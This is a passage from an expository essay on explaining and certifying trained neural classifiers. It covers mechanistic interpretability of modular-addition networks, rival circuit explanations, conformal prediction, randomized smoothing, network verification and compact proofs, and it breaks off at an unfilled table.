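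Zhong and colleagues used the formulas to tell the procedures apart. In the pizza, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so they rated each network from 0 to 1 by how little this distance matters. They also compared how the score changes when the first number's point moves slightly and when the second's does. The two changes are the same if the network averages the points, but generally differ if it multiplies their coordinates.

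| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| How it combines the two points | multiplies coordinates | averages them |
| Score of the right answer | does not depend on the distance | falls as the numbers approach opposite positions |
| Irrelevance of distance in a typical network | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of reactions to the two numbers | 33% | 99% |

As a further check, they isolated single circles in the pizza network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

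The main training choice behind the difference was how much of the network's attention was learned. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how strongly each position in the input contributes to a later step. Usually the network learns to adjust these strengths to the input, but Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention with fixed, equal attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention used the pizza procedure and those with mostly learned attention used the clock procedure, with a fairly sharp switch between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the clock procedure. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that attention can multiply, while the other layers mostly add and gain more from extra width.

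This rule has exceptions, so the training code does not reliably tell us which procedure a network uses. Some networks seem to have combined the clock and pizza procedures, and after several tries a very wide network with fully learned attention ended up using the pizza procedure. A bigger limitation is that only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy on new pairs arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' procedures for later study. Most of the procedures therefore remained unknown, even though the task was simple and the networks made no errors in testing.

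The comparison also depends on what we count as an output. Clocks and pizzas produce the same labels from different scores. If classifiers output their scores along with the labels, a clock and a pizza would have different learned functions, and an outsider could tell them apart without examining their inner workings.

### Two algorithms or one?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and pizza procedures are versions of the same algorithm. The shared algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must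 be 10, because only 10 is on both lists.

This does not work directly for p = 59, because 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. But the networks can do something similar with approximate groups. Each hidden unit is active for numbers that are close together on its circle. Each frequency orders the numbers differently around the circle and so gives different groups, and the right answer is where the active groups overlap. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a method that explores a map by visiting all the neighbours of a place, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Two programs can store the list of places differently and still carry out the same search.

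McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In many of these, they could replace the hidden units' activity with idealized waves without losing accuracy. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to score the correct answer comfortably above the others grows only with the logarithm of p, and the trained networks fit this result. But one type of simple network uses about p/2 frequencies rather than a handful. The researchers don't know why, and they ask whether it has learned something that they and everyone before them missed.

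In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the sums that reach the hidden units in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, the points formed a filled disc, which is the shape that averaging produces. The clock network's points would have formed a circle if it had already added the angles by that stage. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". In networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their points first, the points formed the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flat projection of this surface.

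This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it doesn't quite show that they are the same throughout. Zhong and colleagues measured the final scores, while the disc appears at an earlier stage, and two networks can process the same shape differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared the later stages, but largely by counting holes in the shapes, which would not reveal how strongly a score depends on the distance between the numbers. They describe the networks as "nearly the same", and the small differences were statistically significant.

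Better measurements could resolve part of this disagreement, but part of it is about what we mean by "the same algorithm". McCracken and colleagues' description leaves out how a network forms its groups, so it could be true of both clocks and pizzas even if they differ exactly as Zhong and colleagues said. Similarly, "compute two intermediate results and combine them" is true of both network A and network B.

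### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

This is awkward for Creel, because functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and "which" suggests there is only one. If a network carries out several, we need to know whether they are compatible. A pizza algorithm is also an approximate remainder algorithm, just as a spaniel is also a dog, so the two descriptions do not conflict. Such cases only bring back the question of how high-level a rule must be. It would be more serious if a network fitted two contradictory descriptions at the same level of detail.

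To decide whether two classifiers with the same outputs can use different inner procedures, we need to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its definition on cause and effect. Under this definition, we must be able to translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's intermediate results. If we then change an intermediate result in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network, both must lead to the same outcome.

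A common test of this kind is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the network on one input but give some of its units the values they have for another. Suppose we run network A on (0, 0) and give its first hidden unit the value it has for (0, 1). The unit changes from 0 to 1, and so does the output. If we do the same in network B, the unit stays at 0 and the output doesn't change, so the test distinguishes the two networks even though they give the same output for every input of zeros and ones.

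However, the result can depend on which translations we allow. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four symbols in two pairs. The task is to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching symbols or neither does. One circuit checks each pair and compares the results. The other checks the first pair, works out the final verdict directly from all four symbols, and passes it on. No part of this second circuit holds the result for the second pair, but we can calculate it from the check of the first pair and the final verdict, because the second pair matches exactly when those two agree. If we allow this calculation as part of the translation, the second circuit also carries out the first one's algorithm. Changing the result for the second pair then requires rewiring part of the circuit, not just setting a value.

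If we allow every translation, almost any system counts as carrying out almost any algorithm, an objection that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised against early definitions. But we miss algorithms that seem to be there if we allow none. In a network trained on the task with the two pairs, researchers could not match any groups of units to the intermediate results until they applied a rotation, which describes the same hidden activity along different axes. Most researchers allow simple, linear translations like this, although a small network that repeats sequences of symbols needed a more complicated one. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging the choices by how well the resulting explanations predict what a system will do in new situations.

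The paper also discusses networks that fit an algorithm except for an occasional mistake. Strictly speaking, such a network carries out a slightly different algorithm that includes the mistake. It may still be more informative to say that the network carries out the simpler algorithm and sometimes gets an intermediate result wrong. Most useful classifiers make mistakes, so anyone who describes their procedures will face this choice.

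### Counting rival explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested how many explanations one network can have in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each, on the "exactly one" task. They used two common methods of mechanistic interpretability.

One method searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. It then searched for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logical step, such as "both" or "at least one", that fitted the unit's activity. The circuits had about 536 consistent readings each on average, and 45,543 in total. The other method started with just two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that matched their intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both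 algorithms passed, and together they matched the network perfectly in 159 ways.

One circuit can have several readings. In Network A, the output unit outputs 1 when both hidden units are 1. But the hidden units are never both 0 in normal use, so "the hidden units have equal values" fits all four rows of the table just as well. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit from a second network, and the first two also differ over a combination of values that never occurs. Others differ in the threshold that separates 0 from 1. One hidden unit counts as "not both" if the threshold is about 0, and as "neither" if it is 0.32.

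The figure of 45,543 makes the problem look larger than it is. An interchange intervention can eliminate one of the two readings of network A. If we run the network on (1, 1) but give the first hidden unit its value for (0, 0), both hidden units are 0. The output is then 0, so the output unit requires both to be 1 and does not check whether they are equal. Some of the other rival explanations seem to differ only in wording. In the second network, four of 56 possible formulas passed the interchange test. One is "at least one, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)".

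Some real ambiguity remains, because the 159 matches had already passed a causal test. The ambiguity also grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one match. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

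The training code and performance guarantees can't favour any one of these explanations, because the explanations all concern the same trained network. We can distinguish between them by changing the network's internal states and observing the effects. Setting a particular unit to 0 has a definite effect, even if there are several good ways to summarize many such effects.

### Living with more than one explanation

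Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal tests. An explanation would have to account for every part of the network, except parts shown to make no difference. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a rival for having one more unit.

Stricter tests require an agreed method, which researchers do not yet have for language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares two standard ways to disable a neuron, setting its activity to zero and replacing it with its activity for another input. In one experiment, the results of the two methods disagreed completely for the same neurons. The study also tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model had low confidence in its answer, and less common when it had high confidence.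 If this holds more widely, the ambiguity may be smaller in large models than the counts for tiny networks suggest, at least for clear cases.

Other recent studies disagree about how much the alternatives matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits with different parts carried out the same function in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, which would make the choice between them fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that different but defensible choices of analysis lead to different circuits, and that these are not interchangeable. The first study varied the inputs and the second varied the method of analysis, so both results could be right. The second result is more worrying for anyone who has to rely on a single published explanation.

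Another reply is to accept several levels of description, as McCracken and colleagues do for modular addition. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that different language models with about a billion weights had the same ability but used different mechanisms, much as vertebrates, octopuses and insects all see but rely on different proteins. It similarly recommends that researchers describe the class of solutions instead of looking for a single circuit behind an ability. This works well for comparing networks, but it helps less with the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, which describe the same network at the same level.

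A network might also have no algorithm in a strong sense. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes that a program has such an algorithm only if a much shorter description of its computation exists. A list of all the multiplications in a network doesn't count, and we should not expect a network with arbitrary weights to have an algorithm by this standard. The modular addition networks meet it, since a few lines of trigonometry describe thousands of weights. Whether networks that recognize photographs meet it is an open question, and Lillicrap and Kording's difficulties with compressing them are a reason for doubt. The proposal also supports Creel's choice to put the learned "algorithm" in quotation marks.

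Finally, we could judge an explanation by its purpose. Creel wants people to aim for whichever kind of transparency is most useful for their task. Someone who wants to know how networks A and B will react to faulty sensors needs to know that A adds its inputs and B subtracts them. It makes no difference to them whether we describe A as "at least one, and not both" or as "not (both or neither)". On this view, functional transparency requires only a description that is accurate about what the person needs to know, not the one true description of the network.

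An explanation can be useful for one purpose but not for another. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about a method that finds an algorithm in a network by searching for suitable interventions. Critics pointed out that such an intervention can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use, so the explanation misdescribes how the network usually works. Defenders replied that the explanation still let people predict and control the network's behavior. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to steer a network, but not for a loan applicant who wants to know why it rejected their application, because the dormant pathway played no part in that decision.

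## Proofs about one trained classifier

Researchers can prove statements, called certificates, about one particular trained classifier. A loan applicant might hope that such a proof could settle questions that experiments on a network leave open. Some of these proofs ignore everything inside the classifier, some use every weight, and some are possible only because a person has already worked out how the classifier decides.

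### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses only the classifier's outputs. Instead of a single label it returns a set of labels, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method over decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits and gives each of the ten digits a probability, and we want sets that contain the right digit 90% of the time. The simplest version goes like this:

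1. Take 999 labelled images that the network did not train on, the calibration cases.
2. Give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right digit.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, work out the score that each of the ten digits would have, and return every digit whose score is no higher than the threshold.

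If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every digit to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.3. An image gets the set {7} if the classifier assigns 0.95 to "7", and {4, 9} if it assigns 0.5 to "4" and 0.45 to "9".

The proof is short. With the score for the new image's right digit included, there are 1,000 scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. A score among those 900 does not exceed the threshold, so the set contains the right digit. With n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the threshold is the calibration score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

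*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasizes that the guarantee needs no assumptions about the classifier, and that a more accurate classifier only makes the sets smaller. Even a network that assigned its probabilities at random would satisfy the guarantee, but its sets would contain about nine of the ten digits.

Like an error bound, the 90% is only an average. If a tenth of the images are untidy, the sets could miss the right digit for every one of them. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to guarantee 90% for each individual input is to return all the labels every time. We can learn from the size of a set how unsure the network is about an image, but not which features of the image made it unsure.

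### Randomized smoothing

People can often make an image classifier go wrong by changing an image too slightly to notice. Randomized smoothing guarantees that changes below a certain size won't alter the label. It adds random noise to every number in the input, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the label the classifier gives most often. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls this whole procedure the smoothed classifier. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original.

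Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this kind of noise. In its simplest form, the label stays the same for every input within the distance

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.326. With σ = 0.5 and at least 99% of the vote, the label is therefore certain to stay the same within a distance of 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

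The formula comes from the worst classifier that could produce these votes. It has a flat boundary at a distance of 1.16 from the input, so 99% of the noisy copies fall on the near side. As the input moves straight towards the boundary, the winning label loses votes, and it has only half of them when the input gets there. With any other classifier that produces the same votes, the label loses them no faster. The substitution argument also shows that nobody can prove a larger distance from the votes alone, since the classifier could be this worst one.

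In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the smoothed classifier estimates it from a sample of votes, which leaves a small risk of error. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99.

A distance of 1.16 is a small change to a photograph. A typical photograph for an image classifier consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The certificate would cover a change of about 0.003 to every number, or a change from 0 to 1 in a single one. It would not cover turning one black pixel white, because that changes three numbers by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported an ImageNet classifier that gave the right label, with a certified distance of 0.5, for 49% of the images.

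### Network verification

A verifier is a program that reads a network's weights and tries to prove a statement about every input in some region. This is possible for most networks because their hidden units are simple. A common type, the ReLU, turns its input z into r(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Take a network for the "exactly one" task that computes the score r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁) and outputs 1 if the score is above 0.5. For the input (1, 0) the score is 1. To find out whether the output could change if each input moved by up to 0.2, the verifier looks for a counterexample, which would have to satisfy all of these constraints:

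- x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2.
- Either x₁ ≥ x₂ and the first hidden unit is x₁ − x₂, or x₁ ≤ x₂ and it is 0.
- Either x₂ ≥ x₁ and the second hidden unit is x₂ − x₁, or x₂ ≤ x₁ and it is 0.
- The two hidden units add up to 0.5 or less.

The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.6 throughout the region, so the first hidden unit is at least 0.6 and the last constraint can't hold. The output is therefore always 1. If each input may move by 0.3, the verifier finds the counterexample (0.7, 0.3), whose score is only 0.4.

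Sometimes the verifier has to consider cases separately. Around the input (0, 0), with changes of up to 0.2, each hidden unit can be anything from 0 to 0.4. Adding the two upper limits gives 0.8, which doesn't rule out a score above 0.5. But if x₁ is the larger input, the second unit is 0, and if x₂ is the larger, the first unit is 0. The score is at most 0.4 in both cases, so the output is always 0. The best verifiers work this way on a much larger scale. They calculate limits for every unit, layer by layer, and split the problem into cases when those limits are too loose to settle it.

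Verification is hard because there are so many cases. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good limits rule out most combinations, but not in every network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows how to turn any logical formula of a standard type into a network whose output can reach a certain value only if some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore quickly tell whether any such formula can be satisfied, and most computer scientists believe that no program can do this. The verification problem is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but showing that there is none may take an exhaustive search.

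A yearly competition tests how large a network verifiers can handle in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools did on 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| Networks | Weights | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not settled |
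|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advice to pilots on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The winner did worse on transformers with fewer than 100,000 weights than on VGGNet16, which has 138 million, so difficulty evidently depends on more than size. Part of the difference comes from the set-up. The time limit was 100 seconds per question for the transformers but averaged 20 minutes for VGGNet16, and some of the VGGNet16 questions allowed changes to only one pixel. The designers of the transformer questions had also removed the easy ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, although it came tenth overall. The organizers could have penalized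 a false proof only if another tool had found a counterexample, and the designers had removed the images for which their own attack found one.

Verifiers are programs too, and eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong. The runner-up, which a team at Stony Brook University built with Claude Code in two months, gave none. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

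Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. For one set of small photographs, Ladner and colleagues list a network that labels 83.5% of the test images correctly and provably keeps the right label for 66.0% when every colour value may change by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels only 57.2% correctly and provably keeps the right label for 35.5%.

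### What a robustness certificate leaves open

Verification uses every weight, unlike conformal prediction and smoothing, but it does not necessarily tell us more about how a network decides. The "exactly one" task shows why. The network above subtracts its inputs, like network B in the earlier example. A network that adds them, like network A, can use the score r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Here is how the two compare.

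| | Subtracting network | Adding network |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Certified change around each of these inputs | anything below 0.25 | anything below 0.25 |
| Output for (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 1 |

A perfect verifier would issue the same robustness certificates for both networks at every input they normally receive. Someone with only the certificates could not tell which network adds and which subtracts, or predict what either will do when faulty sensors send 0.6.

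The proofs do differ, since they refer to different hidden units, and we can read the proofs when there are only two units. For a large network, a proof may consist of many thousands of cases, each with numerical limits, and it then has the same weakness as a full trace of a computation.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that verification has so far covered only a network's outputs, and tries to extend it to the network's internal mechanisms. Researchers often discover such a mechanism by watching the network process a single input. The proposed method bounds how much attention can shift when that input changes slightly, and so proves that the mechanism persists for all inputs close to the original. Such a proof would concern a step of the learned procedure, but someone has to find the mechanism first.

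### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a person who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well in fewer steps than a person who has to try every input.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers examined one network and confirmed with measurements that the others worked in the same way. The attention the network gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 40 gets about twelve times as much attention as 38. The network then copies the number with the most attention, and the order of the four numbers has little effect.

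They wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a lower limit on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. Where the explanation did not cover part of the network, the proof had to assume the worst possible behavior from that part. Three of the strategies compare as follows.

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| brute force | nothing about the inside | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
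| cubic | how attention combines the numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| sub-cubic | also that attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, almost 17 million. The cubic proof checks far fewer because attention forms a weighted average. Take the sequence 12, 5, 40, 31. If the network finds the 40 when the only other numbers are 31s and 12s, and also when they are 31s and 5s, it must also find the 40 when 12 and 5 appear together. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The sub-cubic proof also groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group.

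Shorter proofs thus needed more understanding, but they also proved less. The guarantees from other short proofs in the comparison ranged from 67.5% down to almost nothing. Gross and colleagues found that the explanation's accuracy also affected the guarantee. Many of the short proofs replace the network's table of attention strengths with its single strongest pattern. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for networks in which this pattern was more dominant.

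The main obstacle was small errors. The real network always deviates a little from the explanation, and the deviations have no pattern that anyone can describe. They mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on that without showing it. When several worst cases are multiplied together, the possible error can grow to many times the actual error and make the bound vacuous. This happened in a network with one layer.

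The order of events matters for Creel's argument. Gross and colleagues first used the usual methods of mechanistic interpretability to work out how the network finds the largest number, and then wrote the proofs. They say the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. The final theorem is an ordinary performance guarantee, and a reader who learns only that the accuracy is at least 95.3% learns nothing about the network's attention. The proof that gave the tightest guarantee used no understanding of how the network works.

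### Proofs as a test of explanations

Compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied them to a dispute between two research groups that had published different explanations of how the same kind of network works. Given two ways to rearrange five objects, these networks learn to name the single rearrangement, out of 120, that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

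Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed and proposed a third explanation that includes parts of the other two. To test an explanation, they used it to build an idealized version of the network and calculated how far the right answer's score was ahead of the others. They then calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealized version and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

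Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. One of the older explanations gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network, and the other left too much unexplained to yield a useful proof. Using the new explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took, but they proved nothing for roughly half of the networks. When they examined these failures, they found that many of the networks deviated from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the combinations it required.

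This matters because the usual causal tests had not settled which of the rival explanations was right. Wu and colleagues repeated one older group's interventions on a network for which that group's explanation could not be right, and the effects were in the same direction as before. A tight proof is stronger evidence, since a badly wrong explanation would not have produced it. A failed proof is weaker evidence, as Wu and colleagues admit, because the explanation may be partly right and the person who turned it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for a similar reason, because they reward explanations that are both accurate and simple.

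Looking for a proof can also expose a gap in an accepted explanation. In the "pizza" networks for modular addition, researchers knew what the hidden units compute together only because they had tried every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted a proof that did not require trying every input, so they had to work out how the units do this. They found that each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of these areas approximates the curve's integral. This let them compute non-vacuous bounds on that layer's error in time proportional to its number of weights.

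All these networks are tiny, and people wrote the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this manual work the key bottleneck and outlines how a crosscoder, a tool that automatically finds recurring patterns of activity in a network's layers, could in principle supply the explanation. Another approach gives up worst-case guarantees. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, calculates a network's average output from its weights, assuming that errors behave typically. For wide networks this takes less computation than running the network on random inputs. So far the method works on networks with random weights, which have not yet learned a procedure to explain.

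### When the proved property is part of the rule

A defender of guarantees can object that robustness and accuracy are the wrong examples. Suppose someone proves that a network's credit score never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. Rejected applicants then know that a lower income would not have helped them. If the bank approves everyone above a fixed score, an employee who sees it approve one applicant can predict that it would also approve anyone who differs only in earning more. This theorem seems to provide the kind of high-level rule that Creel has in mind.

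Such certificates exist. Wurm notes that regulation requires this property, monotonicity, in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of medicine. A verifier can check it by analyzing two copies of the network together, with inputs that differ only in income, and searching for a case in which the higher income gets the lower score. In the worst case, this is as hard as checking robustness.

Ordinary training does not usually make a network monotonic. The 2026 competition included 50 questions about monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks, and the best tools found a violation every time. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) makes verification part of training. As *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) describes it, training adds a penalty for violations, a verifier checks the result, and the penalty increases until the verifier finds none. Developers can also choose a design that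 makes violations impossible, for example by forbidding negative weights between income and the score.

We can calculate how much such a certificate reveals about the three-word spam filter. Suppose someone proves that adding "prize" or "click" to a message never unblocks it and that adding "meeting" never blocks it. Of the 256 functions that the filter could learn, only 20 have this property. That is a large reduction, and people can describe it in words, unlike the reduction from knowing an error rate. But the 20 include a filter that blocks everything and one that reacts only to "click". Similarly, a credit score that never falls when income rises may ignore income altogether. The certificate also doesn't determine the steps by which the filter decides.

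The objection is therefore right, within limits. A certificate gives partial functional transparency if it covers all inputs, or a class of inputs that people can describe, and if it concerns features that people understand. They can then predict how the verdict responds when those features change. Monotonicity in income meets both conditions. So does the requirement that the ACAS Xu networks not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof that the label of one photograph stays the same under small changes to its pixels meets neither, because it covers only inputs close to that photograph, and people don't give reasons in terms of pixels.

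An unchanged output can still be informative if the change to the input is meaningful. Wurm considers proofs that a verdict would stay the same if a protected attribute, such as an applicant's sex, were different. A proof that covers all applicants rules out the attribute itself as a reason for a rejection, though the network might still infer it from other information. Wurm adds that the strictest version, in which the exact score must not depend on the attribute at all, is the wrong requirement for trained networks. If the attribute correlated with anything in the training data, the score will depend on it at least slightly.

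### Verifying without a specification

For ordinary software, engineers can prove enough partial rules like these to amount to the whole one, because they have a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. A sorting program must return the same items it received, each at least as large as the one before. Finding the largest of four numbers and adding on a clock face also have specifications, which is why Gross and colleagues could prove accuracy over all possible inputs.

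Nobody has a specification for "contains a dog". As Simon and colleagues remarked, people invented deep learning because such a rule is hard to write in terms of pixel values. Labelled photographs can replace a specification, but only for those photographs, and checking a network against them is only a test. Robustness extends each label to images almost identical to the labelled one.

Researchers have tried to prove that a classifier's label stays the same under more meaningful changes to the input. One set of problems in the 2026 competition used sentences that people might type to a chatbot, such as asking whether it is human. Its designers rephrased each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those lists. The verifier then had to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every point in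 the box. The best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

In another set of questions, a second network produced slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the task was to prove that a classifier reads all of them correctly. The best tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. These proofs cover a change that people understand and that no simple range of pixel values could describe. But they apply to real handwriting only if the second network slants digits the way real handwriting does, and nobody has a specification for that either.

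## Reading the learned procedure from the classifier

Nobody can specify in advance how a classifier should recognize a dog or a scam email, but after training, we can examine it and try to find out how it does so. This is easy for some classifiers because each weight corresponds to a word.

### A spam filter with 1,899 weights

Burrell examined a linear spam filter with 1,899 weights, one for each word it checks for. "Our" has a weight of 0.50, so it counts clearly towards spam. "Nigeria" has a weight of about zero, although people who know the old scam about a fortune stuck in a foreign bank might look for that word first. When Burrell deleted "please" and the mention of money from a scam email that the filter had caught, the filter let it through.

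We can explain this completely from the weights. The score is a sum, so we can calculate how much each deletion lowers it and which other deletions would have had the same effect. We also know that the filter ignores word order.

We can't tell from the weights how they came about. "Nigeria" may have a weight near zero because the training mail contained few scams of this type, because the word was just as common in legitimate mail, or because training gave the weight to other words in the same messages. The weights also don't give us the kind of reason a person would give. A person recognizes this scam by its story, and no step in the filter corresponds to the story. Creel makes the same point about learned classifiers in general, that the factors behind their verdicts differ in kind from the reasons people give. So even when we know exactly how a classifier decides, we may think it decides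 badly.

### What makes a model hard to read

Nearly two thousand weights is a lot, but a short email uses only a few dozen of them. Søgaard proposed a test for what makes a readable model inference-opaque. The tester starts with a small model that everyone can follow, such as a decision tree, which assigns a label based on the answers to a few yes/no questions. The tester then adds one property of neural networks and sees whether an expert can still say why, in general, the model gives the outputs it does.

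Most of the properties usually blamed for making classifiers hard to read are not the cause. A decision tree that tests whether someone is over a certain height uses a continuous number and is still readable. A tree can also be nonlinear and easy to follow. One of Søgaard's trees puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other, which no linear classifier can do with color and shape as its two features. A few hidden variables between the inputs and the output are also harmless, since a tree that first calculates an object's mass from its volume and density is still easy to read. Training in many small steps makes it hard to say how the weights resulted from the data, but it can't affect how readable the finished network is, because a random draw could in principle have produced the same weights without any training.

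Size is sufficient to make a model inference-opaque, while continuity, nonlinearity and hidden variables are not. People can grasp that eight positive words in a film review outweigh four negative ones, but not that eight thousand outweigh four thousand, and nobody could follow a tree with a million nested questions. Søgaard also hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque.

The tiny "exactly one" networks, which have thousands of consistent readings, are a possible counterexample. An expert can trace every step of such a network and still not know which description of its procedure is right. It is also unclear whether to measure a network's size by its number of weights or by the length of an accurate description. A network for modular addition has thousands of weights, but a few lines of trigonometry describe what it does. Søgaard's definition concerns what experts can say "upon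 inspection", and nobody could have found the trigonometry by looking at the weights. So the number of weights determines whether we can read a network directly, but whether further analysis can help depends on how short an accurate description can be.

Søgaard expects a trade-off between how short a description of the learned procedure is and how much it includes, much as a half-page summary of a novel has to leave out more than a full-page one. Removing unimportant weights is not enough to make the procedure readable. Researchers can sometimes delete 19 out of 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a classifier with a million weights would still have 50,000 left.

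### Easy and hard questions

Some questions about a model are hard to answer even when we can see every weight. In 2020, the computer scientist Pablo Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard several such questions are for three types of classifier with yes/no features.

The three-word filter with weights 1, 1 and −1 illustrates the questions. It blocks the invitation that contains "prize", "click" and "meeting", with a total of 1. Deleting "prize" lowers the total to 0, so one change is enough to reverse the verdict. "Prize" and "click" together guarantee the verdict, because the total is at least 1 with or without "meeting". "Prize" alone doesn't guarantee it, because the total would be 0 if the message also contained "meeting" but not "click".

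| Question about a verdict | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
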